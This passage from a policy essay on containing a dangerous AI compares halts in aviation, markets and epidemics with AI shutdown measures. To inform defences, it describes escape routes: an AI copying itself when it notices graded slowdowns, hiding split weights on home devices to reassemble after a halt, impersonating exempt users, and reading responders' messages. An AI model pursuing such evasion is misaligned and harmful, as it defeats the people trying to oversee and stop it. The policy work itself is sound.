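| Exemptions ranked in advance | Controllers could usually tell one flight from another | Partly, since companies know their customers but not everything that depends on them | Transfers |
| Yearly tests | Everyone took part, and a test cost little | Yes, if a law or contract requires it | Transfers |
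| Confirmation by call-back | A known counterpart on a secure line | Yes, if the parties set one up | Transfers |
| Automatic expiry | Someone could renew the measure in time | Yes | Transfers |
| Separate national orders in parallel | Each government controlled its own territory | Yes, for computers and networks inside it | Transfers |
| Published numerical triggers | One trusted number, updated every second | No | Transfers if changed |
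| Duties to notify | Health officials could see the outbreak, and an office was always open to hear of it | Partly, since the first party to see the danger varies | Transfers if changed |
| Expert committee advising one decision-maker | Days in which to deliberate | Probably not | Transfers if changed |
| One control point for the whole system | Nearly all the activity passed through it | No, once copies run elsewhere | Does not transfer |
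| A halt that makes the hazard inert | A grounded aircraft cannot take off by itself | No, while hidden copies remain | Does not transfer |
| Reopening by the clock alone | Reopening too early did little harm | Only for some accidents | Does not transfer |
| Ordinary networks to deliver the order | The halt left those networks running | No, since the AI may be using them | Does not transfer |

### The operator acts first

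The FAA's Command Center ordered ground stops every day, so the national stop on 11 September was a larger version of a familiar measure. Developers and cloud companies likewise suspend accounts regularly for fraud or abuse. Their staff have the tools and live information, and are used to working with both. A government office that used its shutdown power once in ten years would have much less practice.

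Practice does not guarantee good judgement. The OpenAI staff who investigated the alert of 27 June 2026 could have stopped the test but let it continue. An operator also has a conflict of interest that the FAA's managers did not, because a company that halts its own model loses revenue and draws attention to its mistake. An official should therefore be able to order the halt if the company refuses, as California's plan proposes.

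Some stops have to happen faster than any operator can decide. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested brakes in simulated markets where hundreds of AI agents traded a stock. One brake stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position, which kept the agents from deepening two price shocks. It worked less well against a fake headline. With 400 agents, 6% of those runs still ended in a crash because the agents sold on the news before any of them had lost money. The paper concludes that the fast part of the control has to be a rule outside the language model. It also recommends that the brake stop an agent from trading without selling its holdings. Forced sales by many agents at once would presumably have pushed the price down further.

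### Smaller steps, exemptions and drills

Graded levels make a holder more willing to act early, because an unnecessary mild measure does little harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a controlled marketplace for AI agents with graded levels of this kind. Automatic monitors would first raise transaction costs for the fastest agents or slow their access, and at the highest level they would pause all non-essential activity. Against an adversary, however, each mild step also serves as a warning, and an agent that noticed its access slowing might copy itself elsewhere before the next step. Holders should therefore be free to start at a high level, as a NORAD commander can under ESCAT.

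Ranking exemptions takes more preparation for AI than it did for aircraft. A controller can usually tell an air ambulance from a private jet, but a developer may not know that a hospital's appointment system uses its model through two other companies' software. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that, before a crisis, governments should understand the downstream effects of restricting AI in essential functions.

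An adversary could also abuse an exemption by impersonating its holder. Some private operators gave false call signs in September 2001, and an AI agent with a hospital's password could pass as the hospital. Moving the hospital's work to a different model on separate servers would be safer than exempting the suspect model.

Regular tests could be more realistic for AI than they are for aviation. A developer can repeatedly run a copy of its model on spare servers and shut it down, whereas nobody can land every airliner for practice. Rehearsing a cut in a national network would be far more disruptive. Neither kind of test seems to be common yet. The *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) from The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, finds that response capacity exists only on paper and that nobody has systematically applied lessons from other sectors.

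Verifying identity during a call-back matters more now than when the FAA adopted the procedure, because software can imitate a minister's voice. The two parties should identify each other by codes or cryptographic keys that they exchanged in person.

### Parallel orders without one control point

On 11 September the US and Canadian governments each ordered their own halt to air traffic, and the two halts worked together without a joint command. Governments could contain an AI in a similar way, each giving orders to the data centres and networks on its own territory. They would need to agree beforehand only on how to warn one another and what to ask for. Two governments could also reach a large share of the machines able to run the biggest models, because the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers and China comes second, according to figures that Wilkinson and colleagues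 cite. Smaller models, however, can run on ordinary computers.

Parallel orders leave gaps wherever a government cannot or will not act, and a gap can matter more than its size suggests. In the tests with trading agents, controlling a random three-quarters of 800 agents prevented few crashes, and a fake headline still crashed the simulated market in 80% to 100% of runs. It did so in 88% of runs when the control covered half of 400 agents, which also left 200 uncontrolled. A simulated stock market cannot show what these percentages would be for an escaped AI.

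*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, acknowledges that no single organisation can reach every part of such a system. It proposes extending the arrangements for tracing, authorising and overseeing agents across all participants. The marketplace in *Distributional AGI Safety* would come closer to a control point, since the same monitors would cover every agent inside it. Either might work well for agents whose owners had joined, but neither would reach an agent that escaped or whose owner never joined. Aviation and finance took decades to build their control points, so the assessment of this feature could change.

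### Numbers, warnings and advice

US exchanges can publish their trigger because everyone can see the same index. AI laws tend to base their triggers on harm instead. As Gomez and colleagues note, California's SB 53 uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are clear, but they are met too late to guide containment. A breach that harms 10,000 users could also fall below both.

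Operators could instead use triggers they can see on their own systems, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test where that is forbidden. Where some harm is always present, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Governments could publish the kinds of event that count as triggers and keep the exact numbers confidential, since an adversary could stay just below a published limit.

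No threshold avoids false alarms entirely. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, an automatic brake set at three standard deviations halted 400 agents built on a DeepSeek model an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. Raising the threshold to five reduced this to 0.2. For agents built on Google's Gemini, the figures were 2.4 and 1.5. Over a trading day of six and a half calm hours, the lower threshold would cause about four needless halts for the DeepSeek agents and sixteen for the Gemini agents. A threshold that suits one model may suit another badly, which is a good reason to keep the number out of statutes. In the same study, the trading pauses that exchanges already use missed the crashes the agents caused.

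Duties to notify need to cover more parties for AI than they do in health. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems. The duty should therefore cover cloud companies and victims as well as developers. It should also start at the first serious alert rather than after an assessment, which a company could draw out for weeks.

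Mengesha would go beyond notice with a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each state in advance what event would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and overlaps in these plans. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if the event occurred and they did nothing. Mengesha suggests that this openness might greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments. Experience in global health supports that only in part, since many governments received the WHO's warnings and then disregarded its advice, so the bond is probably more important than the registry.

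An expert committee suits epidemics because they usually grow over days or weeks, but waiting for its support still caused an eight-day delay in January 2020. In an AI emergency, the official should act first, as the Director-General did in May 2026, and the committee should meet soon afterwards to judge whether the measure should continue. The committee's independence is harder to secure for AI, because many of the people who best understand a model work for the company that made it. They could give evidence but not vote.

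### Which halts should lapse

Automatic expiry would transfer to AI containment, but reopening by the clock would not, although both end a halt at a set time. A 15-minute trading halt ends without a review, whereas an order that expires unless someone renews it forces a review while the halt is still in place. Expiry still carries a risk, because if reviewers fail to agree in time, the order could lapse and release an AI that nobody has made safe.

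Governments can reduce this risk by setting different rules for when each part of an order ends. A restriction on a national network, which hurts everyone, could lapse after three days unless a court or legislature renewed it. A ban on running the suspect model hurts mainly its developer and customers, so it could stay in force until there was evidence that the model was safe.

The evidence would have to include a search for hidden copies. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many people's phones and home computers and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that containment is relaxing, the program reassembles the AI. The AI would first have to obtain passwords to all those devices, and a large model would run very slowly this way, but the scenario shows how an AI could resume after a halt. Gruetzemacher therefore wants computers to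 restart in a "safe mode", with limited functions for diagnosis, and stay in it until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

### An order that does not need the internet

In the precedents, the order to halt was sent over networks that the halt did not affect. Air traffic controllers still had their radios, and the exchange in Chicago learned of trading halts on a conference call. Containing an AI might require disconnecting the same networks that carry the order. The AI might also read the responders' messages, much as OpenAI's agents read the company's stored secrets.

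Responders would need radios or satellite phones that shared nothing with the affected networks, printed contact lists, and people who could reach a switch by hand. They would also need instructions for what to do if no message arrived. Gruetzemacher suggests that operators of critical infrastructure who could not reach anyone might have to shut down by default in the most extreme emergencies. The Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule, but a needless stop there only delayed a train. It would be reckless to let a communications failure black out a country, so it would be better to confine default shutdowns to AI data centres.

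### Would a disaster bring the missing agreements?

Governments sometimes accept agreements after a disaster that they had previously refused. Within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, they adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. But the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania produced no treaty, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster led to a non-binding action plan.

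Wilkinson and colleagues examined the responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because the major economies suffered alike, capable institutions already existed, the cause was clear, and a few authorities could decide. Chernobyl met these conditions fairly well. Fallout crossed many borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members included both Cold War blocs, could host the talks. But the conditions come from a handful of cases examined afterwards, so they are more useful for preparing a response than for predicting whether it will succeed.

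The AI incidents of 2026 met few of the conditions. The harm was small, it fell on particular organisations, and there was no established body like the IAEA to convene governments. A worse incident might prompt governments to do more, but they might still agree only to share warnings. The nuclear notification convention obliges them to report an accident but gives no foreign body the power to shut a reactor, much as the IHR leave control of borders with each country. This is a strong reason to start with features that a country can adopt alone.

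Drafting can also start early. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend keeping draft AI agreements ready, with the main obligations fixed and separate modules for different kinds of crisis. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to adopt it.

### Would governments misuse the power?

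Governments already switch off networks for political reasons. The digital-rights organisation Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including some during protests and school exams. An official with the legal power to halt AI could use that power against a chatbot that criticised the government or a company that had refused a contract.

Research on emergency powers gives this worry some support. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) compared constitutions around the world and found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where emergency provisions gave the executive more advantages. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power. A comparison between countries cannot prove this, since badly governed countries may both write such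 constitutions and handle disasters poorly, but the finding is evidence against assuming that more emergency power leads to a better response.

Time limits are a weak safeguard if the holder can renew its own power. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents renewed the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for only a week or two. After that, the legislature would have to approve the emergency every two months, by a simple majority the first time, then by 60%, then 70%, and 80% from then on. Renewal would get harder over time, whereas the committee that reviews the polio emergency finds it easy to renew.

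Defenders of new powers can reply that governments already hold broader ones. The US president's wartime control of communications, or a British minister's power to suspend a network, affects far more people than an order against a single model. A statute that named the measure, the grounds and the reviewing court would leave less room for abuse. But this reply works only if legislators narrow the old power when they grant the new one, because otherwise the government has both.

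The first section's comparison of expected losses left misuse out, but it is easy to add. Let *n* be the number of alarms a year and *M* the loss from misuse in an average year. Delegation then pays when

*n*·[*p·g·T* − (1 − *p*)·*f·C*] > *M*

With the invented figures used there and twelve hours of consultation, acting at once gains $1.2 billion per alarm, or $0.12 billion a year if an alarm comes once in ten years. A 5% yearly chance of a misuse that costs $5 billion makes *M* $0.25 billion a year, so the power is not worth having. If a narrower power capped the cost of a misuse at $1 billion, *M* would fall to $0.05 billion and the power would be worth having, provided it could still stop the hazard. A power for rarer emergencies gains less per year, so it should be narrower.

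Needless shutdowns can also come from honest mistakes. Gruetzemacher recommends making shutdowns less harmful, with more robust supplies of food, medicine and electricity. He expects officials to be more willing to act if they know the damage will be manageable. But a less harmful shutdown is also more tempting to misuse.

### Do the precedents mislead?

In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, which reminded US officials of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped the programme after some of them developed a paralysing illness. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and May used the case to warn against reasoning from one vivid precedent. They advised officials to list how a precedent resembles and differs from the present situation before relying on it.

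The choice of cases can also mislead. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) examined the claim that repressing trade unions had helped economies such as South Korea and Taiwan grow quickly. The link looked convincing among the successful economies but largely disappeared in a wider sample of developing countries. Similarly, someone who studied only the safe landing of 4,500 aircraft might credit Sliney's loose mandate because they hadn't seen cases where loose mandates ended badly.

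The precedents include many failures, such as China's stock market circuit breaker, the late Ebola declaration of 2014 and NORAD's false alert of 1979. Several verdicts are based more on these failures than on the successes. Some selection bias remains because all three fields had an authority that could act and kept records. Emergencies in which nobody had such authority are harder to find and study.

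Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, answers the more general objection that AI is too different from older technologies. Critics argue that institutions designed for nuclear technology cannot serve as templates because AI is software, private companies lead its development and it changes quickly. Hatz reviewed 43 works and found that many did not need a template, because they used the nuclear comparison to borrow concepts, identify what would fail and make ambitious proposals discussable. It is useful to find that a successful policy depends on a condition AI lacks, and the last four rows of the table give findings of this kind. Hatz also reports that historians of the subject warn that a single case offers no counterfactual.

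Policymakers can fall into what *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls an "analogy trap" when they fit AI into an inherited category such as software, infrastructure or a platform. Each category captures some features of AI but obscures others. Judging design features one at a time partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't require deciding whether an AI is more like an aircraft or a virus. Similarly, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons from oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented their data, without claiming that AI companies share their motives.

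*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, is one of the few attempts to measure whether AI failures repeat older ones. With examples from outside AI, accuracy in classifying how unseen governance failures came about rose from 75% to 83%. This suggests some common patterns, but the check against official findings was small. A language model matched the cause named by an official inquiry in 8 of 11 cases, and the researchers' own coding scheme did so in 4 of 8. Even if AI failures resemble older ones, the same remedy may not work for both.

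### What writers on AI have taken from these fields

The most popular model is the circuit breaker from finance, which Gruetzemacher, *Distributional AGI Safety* and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* all propose for AI. The first two drop the fixed time at which markets reopen. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, agents would resume full operation only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. The delay damps feedback before a circuit breaker trips and gives people time to respond, but it slows every transaction, even when nothing is wrong.

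Writers disagree more about automatic activation. Wilkinson and colleagues favour it for governments' contingency powers, while Gruetzemacher would mostly reserve it for accidents and require higher-level approval for each more severe step against an adversary. His approach fits the precedents better where the response to a false alarm would be hard to undo. Automatic activation could still suit the milder powers that Wilkinson and colleagues list, such as demanding data quickly and opening international channels.

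They also want public AI safety institutes to have formal authority in a crisis, whereas the experience of 2001 favours giving it to operators. The two approaches are compatible if the institute uses its authority only when a company refuses.

Mengesha and Gomez and colleagues use the duties to notify in the WHO's International Health Regulations as a model, while Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to COVID-19 as the failure that AI governance must avoid. Both views are fair, because governments relayed warnings much more reliably than they followed the WHO's advice.

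Hatz's review uses aviation mainly for ideas about safety regulators and incident investigation. The 2001 airspace closure suggests two more features, practised operators and separate national orders, which matter more once an emergency has begun. Gruetzemacher wants protocols, negotiated in advance, for shutting systems down in many countries at once, which is more ambitious than separate orders. He also concedes that an AI entrenched around the world might leave governments to choose between coordinating and violating one another's sovereignty. Separate orders are easier to arrange, but governments would still face that choice if a country hosting a copy of the AI refused to act.
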